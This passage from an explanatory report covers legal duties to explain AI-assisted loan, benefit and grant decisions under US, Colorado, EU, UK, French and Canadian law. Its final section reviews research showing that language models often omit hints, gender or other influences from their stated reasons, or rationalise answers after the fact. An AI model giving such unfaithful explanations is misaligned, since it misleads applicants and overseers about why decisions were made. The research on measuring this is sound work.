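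The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of either circular before citing it. Withdrawal would change little, because a circular only sets out how the CFPB reads the law. The duty to give specific reasons is in ECOA itself, and the warning against ticking the closest box is in the commentary to Regulation B. An applicant can also sue under ECOA without waiting for an agency to act, and can claim her losses, legal fees and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

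States can act too. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used AI models in underwriting. Much of the case concerned discrimination, with the attorney general alleging that Earnest had not tested its models for unfair effects and that one model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. She also alleged that Earnest's adverse action notices did not give applicants accurate reasons. Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on how accurate a notice about an AI model's decision has to be.

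### When Colorado's new law applies

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, adds a duty that extends well beyond credit. From 1 January 2027, it covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services. The bill replaced the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which never took effect. It drops the earlier Act's impact assessments and risk management programmes and relies on notices, explanations and a right to human review (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

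The Act applies only if a tool's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. It excludes several common uses of language models: translation, summarising or organising information for a person to review, and writing text that does not determine any decision. The lender could not rely on these exclusions because its model recommends refusing the loan. They might apply if the lender asked the model only for a summary of the file, although a summary that emphasises two late rent payments could influence an officer as much as a recommendation would.

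Proving that a memo influenced an officer is difficult. In August 2026 Colorado's Department of Law published draft rules and asked the public to choose between two tests. The choice would decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools fell under the Act, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). The department made its choice in its second draft, of 6 October. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), that draft presumes influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. The loan refusal meets all three conditions. The lender could rebut the presumption by showing that it consistently applied a hard cut-off, or that the officer independently reviewed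 substantial information.

Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that the presumption treats agreement with the model as influence by it, since it applies even when a trained officer reaches the same conclusion on her own. He is right that agreement and influence differ, but the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the lender, unlike the applicant, has the officer's notes.

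### What a Colorado notice has to name

A deployer has 30 days after an adverse decision to send the notice. Under the Act, the notice must describe the decision and the tool's role in it in plain language, tell the person how to request more information about the tool and its data, and explain the person's rights. The Act leaves the details to the attorney general's rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the department has adopted these rules and that they define financial services to include loan servicing and debt collection.

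A lender should take the exact wording from the adopted rules, because the department revised them after publishing its first draft. That August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), was very specific about what the notice should name:

- the decision, for example "Bank ABC closed your checking account"
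- what the deployer used the tool for, the part it played, and the part any human reviewer played
- the principal reasons for the outcome
- any inference or score behind those reasons, with the personal data it came from and, for a score, the person's own result
- any fact that led to an automatic refusal
- any missing information that led to the refusal, and what the deployer would need in order to decide

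The principal reasons do not appear in the Act's list, and the draft seems to have borrowed them from credit law. It rejects "internal standards or policies" as a reason, as Regulation B does, and accepts "credit score and length of employment". Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argued in a comment on the October draft that people cannot challenge a decision when the only reason given is a category of data. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises her comment. Telling a job applicant that the employer considered "employment information" gives her nothing to investigate. If she were told that her record showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she could dispute the record or the way the employer applied the requirement. The same criticism applies to a credit notice that mentions only "income".

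The August draft also stated that a deployer does not comply with the Act if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons why the tool influenced the decision, or how the tool used the person's data. This extends the CFPB's 2022 position to jobs, housing and insurance. A company using a hosted model would find the rule hard to meet. Developers must give deployers the information they reasonably need for their notices, but, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, the Act exempts some developers whose products are used in such decisions without their knowledge. The provider of a general-purpose model could be exempt, and a lender using the model would then have to find the reasons through its own tests.

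On request, a deployer must also identify the tool, its version and its developer, and the types and sources of personal data the tool used. Both drafts required the deployer to name each source. The lender could easily name the landlord, but Crenshaw argues that companies buying data through several intermediaries often cannot trace its source, and that identifying categories of source should be enough.

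### How Colorado treats lenders

The August draft allowed a lender that already owed a notice under ECOA or the FCRA to use that notice for Colorado too, provided it went out within 30 days of the decision. The lender had to add instructions for requesting information and an explanation of rights, but did not have to describe the tool's role. The lender's letter would therefore give the applicant the principal reasons and instructions for asking about the tool, but would not have to disclose that a model recommended refusal and an officer agreed.

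The applicant could probably find out anyway. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to show customers all the data AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes. The Chamber wants to limit access to the underlying data because customers could use scores to work out how a proprietary model works. Both drafts of the rules counted a tool's recommendation as part of a person's data. If the adopted rules keep that provision, the applicant could compare the memo with her letter. If the letter cited late rent but the memo cited only income, the lender would need evidence of which was right.

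### Human review and trade secrets

After a refusal, the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review" as far as this is commercially reasonable. The Act requires a trained reviewer who has authority to change the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence and does not simply defer to the tool. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the principal factors behind its output. Under the August draft, the reviewer would preferably be someone who had not made the original decision, automated tools could not assist in the review, and the reviewer would have 45 days to reply with reasons specific to the evidence.

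In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a woman a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the cut-off, and may stop there without re-examining the evidence. That makes sense for a fixed threshold, but it is much less clear what it would mean to confirm that a language model worked properly when nobody specified how much two late rent payments should count. For the loan, a reviewer would do better to start again from the bank statements and the landlord's note.

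The Act does not require anyone to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Under the August draft, a deployer that withheld something on those grounds had to tell the person. In the EU, by contrast, an authority or court decides what may stay secret. Colorado also does not let people correct a tool's opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant could have the lender correct a rent payment wrongly recorded as late, but she would have to ask for human review to dispute the model's assessment that she is a poor risk.

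### Objections and the xAI lawsuit

Business groups told the department that the rules might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication. The department said only that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a statement that Crenshaw notes is not binding. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations objected instead that deployers could use parts of the draft to evade responsibility. A lender might use the grounds for rebutting the presumption of influence in this way, by keeping careful records of "independent" reviews that almost always agreed with the model.

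It is uncertain when the attorney general can begin to enforce the Act. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the old law, and the federal government moved to join the case. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes this as the federal government's first intervention against a state AI law. The court ordered the attorney general not to pursue violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days afterward. The order covers the old law and any replacement passed in the same session. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended.

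Once enforcement starts, penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, although until 2030 companies will usually first get 60 days to fix the violation. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so while the order lasts, a Colorado lender faces more risk from an ECOA claim over an inaccurate notice than from the Act.

### California and Minnesota

California's rules on automated decision-making technology also apply from 1 January 2027, but they cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that, to stay outside the rules, a company needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The loan officer would pass this test by studying the file, but not by reading only the memo. The technology industry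 group CCIA (2026) cited California's threshold when it asked Colorado to tighten its own.

A company covered by the rules must describe the tool before using it, including what part a human plays. Afterwards, a person can ask what the tool was for, how it processed her information, what it produced and how the company used the result. With some exceptions, the company must also let her opt out or appeal to a human. These rights would give her a good account of the process, which is different from a list of the principal reasons for the decision.

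The rules expressly cover lending but would probably do little for a loan applicant. They are based on California's privacy act, which exempts personal information already subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. That includes most of the information people give a lender when they apply for a loan. A rejected job applicant is more likely to benefit, if the employer is large enough for the privacy act to apply.

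Minnesota's privacy act, in force since 31 July 2025, comes closest to giving applicants the explanation they are likely to want. When profiling contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected can question the result and learn why the profiling led to it. If feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do to get one in future. If the decision rested on inaccurate data, they can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered.

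A notice under ECOA does not have to include such advice. If low income and late rent would each have led to a refusal, an answer under the Minnesota law would have to cover both. But Minnesota exempts banks, credit unions and data covered by the federal financial privacy law, so the right will rarely apply to a loan. It is more useful to a tenant whom a large landlord rejects because of a screening profile.

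### The same refusal under each law

A letter that satisfies one of these laws can violate another. Suppose a lender wrote that a language model had recommended refusal and an officer had confirmed it. The letter would describe the tool's role, as Colorado's Act requires of most deployers, but it would violate ECOA because it gives no reason for the refusal. A letter that cited only two late rent payments could satisfy ECOA without revealing that a model was involved.

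| Law | What the lender must tell the applicant unprompted | What she can ask for | Whether it covers this refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | The principal reasons, or her right to request them | The reasons, if the notice left them out | Yes |
| FCRA | The credit agency and score, if the lender used a report; her right to ask about other outside information | A free credit report; the nature of the other information | Only if outside information contributed |
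| Colorado SB 26-189 | Under the August draft, her federal notice plus instructions and an explanation of her rights | Details of the tool; her data and corrections; human review | From 1 January 2027, if the memo materially influenced the decision |
| California's rules | Before use, how the tool works and what part a human plays | The tool's purpose, processing and output; usually an opt-out or appeal | Probably not, because most loan data are exempt |
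| Minnesota's privacy act | No separate notice of reasons after a decision | The reason and, if feasible, what would have changed the result | Probably not, because most lenders or their data are exempt |

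## When a public authority decides with a language model

A public authority can refuse a benefit only where the law allows it to. Its reasons must connect the facts of the claim to a legal rule, and a court can annul the decision if they don't. This generally holds whether an official or software made the decision. A private lender has more freedom, because it can refuse a loan under any lawful policy as long as the reasons it gives are the real ones.

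Suppose a man claims a disability benefit that the law grants to people who cannot walk more than 50 metres without severe pain. His doctor writes that he usually has to stop after 40 metres. A physiotherapist who examined him once reports that he walked 200 metres. The file also records two missed appointments, which have no bearing on how far he can walk. A language model reads the file and drafts a refusal that relies on the physiotherapist's report. An official corrects the spelling of the man's name and signs the refusal. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a real tool with a smaller task, summarising disability benefit claims.

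### Where the duty comes from

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". The article binds the EU's own institutions. National authorities owe a similar duty under the general principles of EU law when they apply EU law, and otherwise under national law. The Court of Justice requires reasons clear enough for the person to understand the decision and for a court to review it.

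In the United States, the Constitution forbids the government to take away life, liberty or property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this rule applies when officials want to stop someone's welfare payments, and required the decision-maker to state the reasons and the evidence. The law is less settled on whether first-time claimants have the same protection. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts also set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions by federal agencies. An agency must show a rational connection between the facts and its choice, and the court considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time.

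UK common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but courts require them where fairness demands it, and statutes require them for many benefit decisions. The reasons must deal with the main points in dispute, so the man's letter should explain why one examination outweighed his doctor's account. The authority may not be able to correct inadequate reasons later. In 1995 the Court of Appeal refused to let Westminster council defend a homelessness decision with reasons different from those in its letter.

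A claimant who wins in court may still not get the benefit, because the authority usually has to decide again and can reach the same result for better reasons.

### Whether the reasons must describe the cause

None of these rules obviously requires an authority to explain its software. A legal reason justifies a decision by showing that the law and the evidence support it. It need not describe how a brain or a computer produced the decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached a decision. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans are applying a double standard. On this view of legal reasons, the refusal is lawful if the letter applies the right test and cites evidence that supports the result, whoever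 or whatever drafted it.

But an official who adopts a model's recommendation and writes the reasons afterwards may conceal what decided the case. Perhaps the missed appointments led the model to give less weight to the man's account and more to the physiotherapist's. The official would not know this, and the letter would not mention it. This matters because a court can annul a decision that an irrelevant fact influenced, even if the authority could have properly reached the same result. German law requires authorities to state the main grounds that *moved* them to decide. American courts will look behind an agency's stated reasons if there is strong evidence of bad faith. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's reason for adding it appeared contrived.

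Which argument is better depends on why the claim was refused. If the law denied the benefit to anyone with savings above a fixed limit, and the man's savings exceeded it, the comparison with human officials would be convincing. Any correct application of the rule would end in refusal, however the model worked. But his actual claim depends on which report to believe. If the official read both and decided for herself that the examination was better evidence, the letter can state her reasons, although the draft may have swayed her. If she only corrected his name, the letter describes someone weighing the evidence when no person did.

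A claimant's missed appointments can also prejudice a human official, who may then leave them out of her letter. But an official can be asked under oath what she considered, and her prejudices affect only her own cases, while a model could repeat the same mistake in every claim the authority receives. The authority can also run the model again without the missed appointments, which it cannot do with a person. The difficulty of knowing how officials reach their decisions is therefore a weaker excuse for the authority than it first appears.

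### France's limit on self-learning algorithms

In its decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a new law that let authorities decide individual cases solely by algorithm. The law's opponents had objected that authorities would give up their power to judge each case, and that with self-learning algorithms they would not know which rules they had applied. The Council's reasons were that the algorithm could only apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance, and that there were safeguards.

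The authority must state in its decision that it used an algorithm, and describe the algorithm's main features on request. It may not rely on the algorithm alone if secrecy prevents this, if the processing involves sensitive data, such as health data, or if it is answering an administrative appeal. The authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The Council concluded that an authority cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

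A French authority therefore could not leave the disability claim to a model alone, because the file contains medical records. For a claim without sensitive data, the authority might argue that a language model isn't self-learning in this sense, since its weights normally stay fixed during use. That is true of a single version, but the provider of a hosted model can replace it, and the authority would have to approve each replacement. The authority would also struggle to show that it had defined the criteria in advance. If its instruction is "assess whether this person qualifies", the model supplies most of the criteria.

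These limits don't apply when an official makes the final decision, but other French duties do. The national ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), explains that these duties cover any algorithm that helps make an individual administrative decision. On request, the authority must disclose how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used, and what weight each criterion had in the person's case. A scoring formula contains these weights, but an authority using a language model could at best estimate them through tests.

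### Secret scores in Houston

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD*, a school district judged teachers partly by scores that a private company, SAS, calculated from their pupils' test results. The district aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017). SAS kept its software secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. An expert for the teachers had far more access than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. The district would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because it would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

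The court relied on a 1982 case about air traffic controllers dismissed for drug use, who had won because they could not have their urine samples retested. Teachers likewise had to be able to test their scores. The court did not think SAS had to reveal its trade secrets, but a public agency that cannot respect due process while using a secret algorithm has to give up the policy.

The district had argued that a score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The court did not believe this, given the district's policy of removing low scorers. An authority whose officials sign nearly every draft a model produces could expect the same reaction.

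The ruling only allowed the teachers to continue with their procedural claim, that they were entitled to a way to check their scores. Education Week (2017) reported in October that the case had settled. The court rejected their separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way to judge teachers. It reasoned that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so the teachers could not insist on a better method.

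On the same reasoning, the disability claimant could ask for the file, the instructions and the model version to test the recommendation. But he would learn less from a test than the teachers would have. A teacher's score was accurate if SAS had applied its own formula correctly to the right data. A language model has no such formula for eligibility, and a different answer on a second run does not prove that the first was a mistake.

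### What Canadian departments must explain

Canada's federal departments follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive applies even if the software only summarises a client's information for the officer who decides. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms this and also lists generative AI and recommendations to deny benefits as covered. Colorado's law, by contrast, excludes some summaries.

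The directive sorts systems into four levels by the likely impact of their decisions. Under the 2023 version, a department using a system above the lowest level has to explain in plain language, whenever it denies a benefit:

- the role the system played
- the training data and the client's data, with their sources
- the criteria the system used to evaluate the client's data, and the operations it applied
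- the system's output, and how to interpret it
- the justification for the decision, including the principal factors

Only the last item is a statement of reasons in the traditional sense. A department that sent the disability claimant a sound legal justification would still have to explain to him what part the model played. The third item raises the same problem as the EU right to learn the principles "actually applied", because the department knows what it told the model to do but not whether the model did it.

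The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed that departments also explain how officers used the output. In the example, the man would learn that the official had changed only the spelling of his name. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the directive was amended on 24 June 2025 to make systems more transparent and improve testing, so the exact requirements are those in the amended text.

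In the 2023 version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also required departments that used proprietary software components to obtain and keep every released version of them, and to retain the right to test them. Hosted models can hardly satisfy this rule because their providers rarely hand over the model. A department would probably need an open-weight model or a formal exception.

The directive is an internal government instruction, and the Treasury Board decides what happens when a department breaks it. In court, the claimant would do better to rely on the Supreme Court's 2019 *Vavilov* decision, under which a defensible result is not enough and officials must justify a decision through the reasons they give.

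### Rulings on decisions that relied on generated text

Courts in several countries have reviewed official decisions that relied on generated text. Most of these cases involve invented sources. In August 2026 the Gujarat High Court in India quashed a tax order because the officer had relied only on AI-generated judgments, and it called for strict verification and human oversight (LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026)). In Tasmania, the parole board had barred Susan Neill-Fraser, who was on parole after a murder conviction, from asserting her innocence through the media. A document behind the restriction cited cases that did not exist. SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026) reports that the state conceded the conditions were invalid, so the court did not have to decide what reasons would have been adequate.

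A UK judge suspected that AI had written part of an asylum refusal because the refusal cited a government policy document that apparently never existed. The Law Platform reports that he likened this to relying on "bogus evidence". He did not establish that officials had used AI, but the citation was a serious defect either way.

An invented source does not always determine whether a decision stands. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, describes a labour commissioner who relied on a non-existent judgment to let six dismissed post office workers pursue their claims. The Labour Court criticised him but held his ruling void because the post office's insolvency protection barred the claims. In Germany, an administrative court disclosed that AI research for one of its own judgments had produced faulty references. It stood by its findings because other sources supported them, according to VISAGUARD's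 *Administrative Court of Hesse reveals use of AI in writing judgments*.

Anyone who looked up the sources could find these errors. The disability letter would pass that check, because both reports exist and the legal test is correct. Two other rulings are more relevant to the letter because they address who did the reasoning.

On 22 April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award in which every legal citation was invented. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning. The court accepted that arbitrators may use AI for research, structure and drafting, but they may not hand over the legal analysis or the decision, or adopt generated text without careful review (Taylor Wessing, 2026). According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ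 v Santé Québec*, the court held that a judicial decision is legitimate because of the reasoning its maker provides, which a rationalisation from outside cannot replace. By that standard, an official who only corrects a name in a generated decision has not given reasons for it.

An arbitrator is not a public authority, and the court relied partly on the parties' right to choose who decides their dispute, which a benefits claimant does not have. But public law bars officials from handing over their powers without authority, which leads to much the same result. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) reports that the court also worried that AI's programmed logic is too rigid for discretionary decisions. That objection applies better to a scoring rule than to a language model, which can give different answers to the same question.

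The American case concerned more than 1,400 research and arts grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants, asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and adopted its answers as grounds for cancelling grants. The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided "context" for the decisions. According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), the court replied that the classifications were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

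The court ruled against the government on 7 May 2026. CBS News reports that the grounds were free speech, equal protection and a lack of statutory authority, so the ruling does not settle how well an agency must explain a decision it reached with a model, but it does show that generated text can be evidence of why officials acted. One rationale for cancelling a grant was that the book in question "explores a Black-led project". If the disability claimant obtained the model's working notes and they mentioned his missed appointments, he could use them as evidence of the agency's reasons, although he would still have to show that they influenced the decision.

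Claimants can't ask for such records if they don't know that a model was involved. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that the UK Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise the case and one to search policy, and does not tell claimants. Its experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. If a summary left out a threat the asylum seeker had described, the official might never weigh it, and the refusal letter could look complete to anyone who had not read the interview record.

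## Whether the model's own stated reasons can be used

The easiest way to explain the refusal is to ask the model for its reasons, and the memo is already an answer of this kind. To measure how far such answers can be trusted, researchers run counterfactual tests, which check whether the factor that changed the output appears in the model's explanation. The results range from poor to fairly good, depending on the model, the kind of influence and, to a worrying degree, how the researchers score the tests.

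### Reasons before the answer, after it, and in summary

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can affect the answer, but often it hardly does. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), researchers tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the deletions changed the answer. The tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and solving maths problems, were fairly easy, so a deleted sentence may have been redundant. Models trained specifically to reason depended more on their written steps.

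A reason that the user requests after the model has answered cannot have affected the answer. This applies to the memo if the model wrote it after the word "refuse". The model was then computing a likely continuation of a text that contained the applicant's documents and a refusal. The memo may well reflect what mattered, because the same weights were processing the same documents, but the model had no written record of the earlier computation. If the loan officer asks again next month, she will get a new text, possibly from a newer version of the model.

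Some providers hide the chain of thought and return only a short summary, typically written by a cheaper and less capable model, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). If such a summary didn't mention the late rent, the lender could not tell whether the chain of thought had omitted it or the summarizing model had.

Ordinary training does little to make a model's stated reasons true. A model first learns to continue human writing, in which explanations of loan refusals usually mention income and debts. If it recommends refusing a loan, it is therefore likely to cite income or debts, whatever led to the recommendation. Developers then train the model further on ratings of its responses. Raters can judge whether an explanation is clear and sensible but cannot see the computation behind it, so their ratings reward explanations that sound right.

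### What models leave out when a hint changes their answer

The most common test plants a hint in a question and checks whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applies this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without help, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen that answer before, and an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the suggested answer. In those cases the hint had very probably changed the output, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

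This happened 10,276 times with text hints. Another language model read the reasoning and judged that it acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not reliably do better. The models acknowledged the illicit answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. A loan file can easily contain something like that earlier answer, such as a note that the lender turned the same woman down a year ago.

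A chain of thought can also mention an influence that the visible answer leaves out. Young (2026) searched the same experiments for telltale words in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* and found that only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases. Both the reasoning and the answer mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young hypothesizes that rewarding only correct answers in training may teach a model to keep the hint in its reasoning, where it is useful, and drop it from the answer, where it could look suspicious. But the prompt told the models only to select an answer, so a short reply without the hint was not necessarily a misleading explanation. A lender that keeps the memo but not the reasoning may still be discarding the more informative text.

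Miles Turpin and colleagues used the method in 2023, before these models were released, and showed that a suggested answer could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, established the six kinds of hint that Young used. Young reports that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. His own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of a mention. Because results for the same model can differ this much between studies, a lender cannot apply a published rate to its own system.

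Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, measured much lower rates in two small recent models, 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.0% for Gemma-4-12B. They also told the models to ignore any opinion in the prompt and decide on the evidence. When the hint still changed the answer, Qwen mentioned it 1.9% of the time and Gemma never did. Similarly, if a lender tells its model to disregard the applicant's postcode, the instruction might reduce the postcode's influence but make any remaining influence harder to spot in the memo.

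Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones, and that every explanation is incomplete to some degree. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. Allowing more computation for the reasoning also raised the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings.

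This is a good objection to calling such models deceptive, but it doesn't help the lender much. Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that did not. An incomplete memo can lead a US lender to send an unlawful notice, even if every reason in the memo is true.

### Contradictions without a hint

Hints such as a professor's opinion are artificial and rarely appear in loan files. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions instead. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Did film A come out later than film B?" and "Did film B come out later than film A?", where the right answer is yes to one and no to the other. Each of 15 leading models answered every question ten times and gave its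 reasoning.

A pair of questions counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model had to answer one version correctly at least 50 percentage points more often than the other. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points. The version it got wrong had to be the one where this lean pointed to the wrong answer. Such a pair suggests that the model was inclined to say yes or no from the start and then wrote an argument to fit. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When the question was reversed, it still said no in 63% of its answers, and in one of them it argued that "south of" meant little for places on different continents.

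Such pairs made up 13.49% of the total for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These percentages look far better than those from the hint tests partly because they are shares of all questions, including the many in which nothing misleading was at work.

The cause is also uncertain. Rewording a question may lead a model to recall different facts, in which case its reasoning would accurately reflect faulty recall. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect the lean in a model's internal activity before the reasoning began. Training on human ratings cannot be the whole explanation, since a version of Llama without that training also produced such pairs.

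A lender could run a similar test by giving the model one file and asking in some runs whether to approve the loan and in others whether to refuse it. If the model answered no to both questions and wrote a sensible memo each time, either memo would be weak evidence of why it gave that answer.

### Comparing stated with measured influence

A more general approach is to measure how much each fact in the input changes the answer and check whether the model cites the facts that matter most. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) begins with a case in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other applicant, who was now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

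In their main experiments, the researchers had a second language model list the facts in each question and write new versions with one fact removed or replaced. The model under test answered each version 50 times. The researchers measured how much each change shifted the answers, counted how often the explanations cited each fact, and calculated the correlation between the two. The score would be 1 if the model cited facts in proportion to their influence and 0 if its citations were unrelated to influence.

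On 30 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The samples were small, the margins of error were wide, and all three models are now old. The individual cases are more useful than the averages. In one medical question, the patient's mental state affected Claude's answer more than any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect. In a question about a rich man and a poor man, GPT-4o declined to choose between them and said the question was ambiguous. Without the information about their wealth, it often did choose, so its caution came partly from that information, which its explanations left out.

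AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, come closest to the loan case. They gave three small open models 21 facts about real loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform, and asked how likely the borrower was to repay. They then used attribution to estimate how much each fact had influenced the answers. The models' own explanations often did not match these estimates. Part of the mismatch may be because one question asked whether a type of fact would generally help or harm an application. A model could answer that correctly about lending and still be wrong about how the fact affected its own answers. These models were also much weaker than the hosted models a lender would probably rent today.

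### Evidence that stated reasons are informative

The best results for self-explanations come from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model judged short profiles, for example whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to quit, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted how it would judge a similar profile, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

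(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 79%, a gain of 9 out of a possible 30 percentage points, the score would be 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help a little, regardless of its source, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains information that another model's explanation does not.

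Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. For example, in one dilemma GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when it could have swerved into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the genders were swapped, it swerved. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a similar design with human participants as well as models, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes that study's findings as positive.

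In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models to put numbers on their own preferences. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Random weights determined how much each character cared about five features, such as ceiling height, and the training examples showed the choices but not the weights. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers had the models make new choices to work out which weights they had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature.

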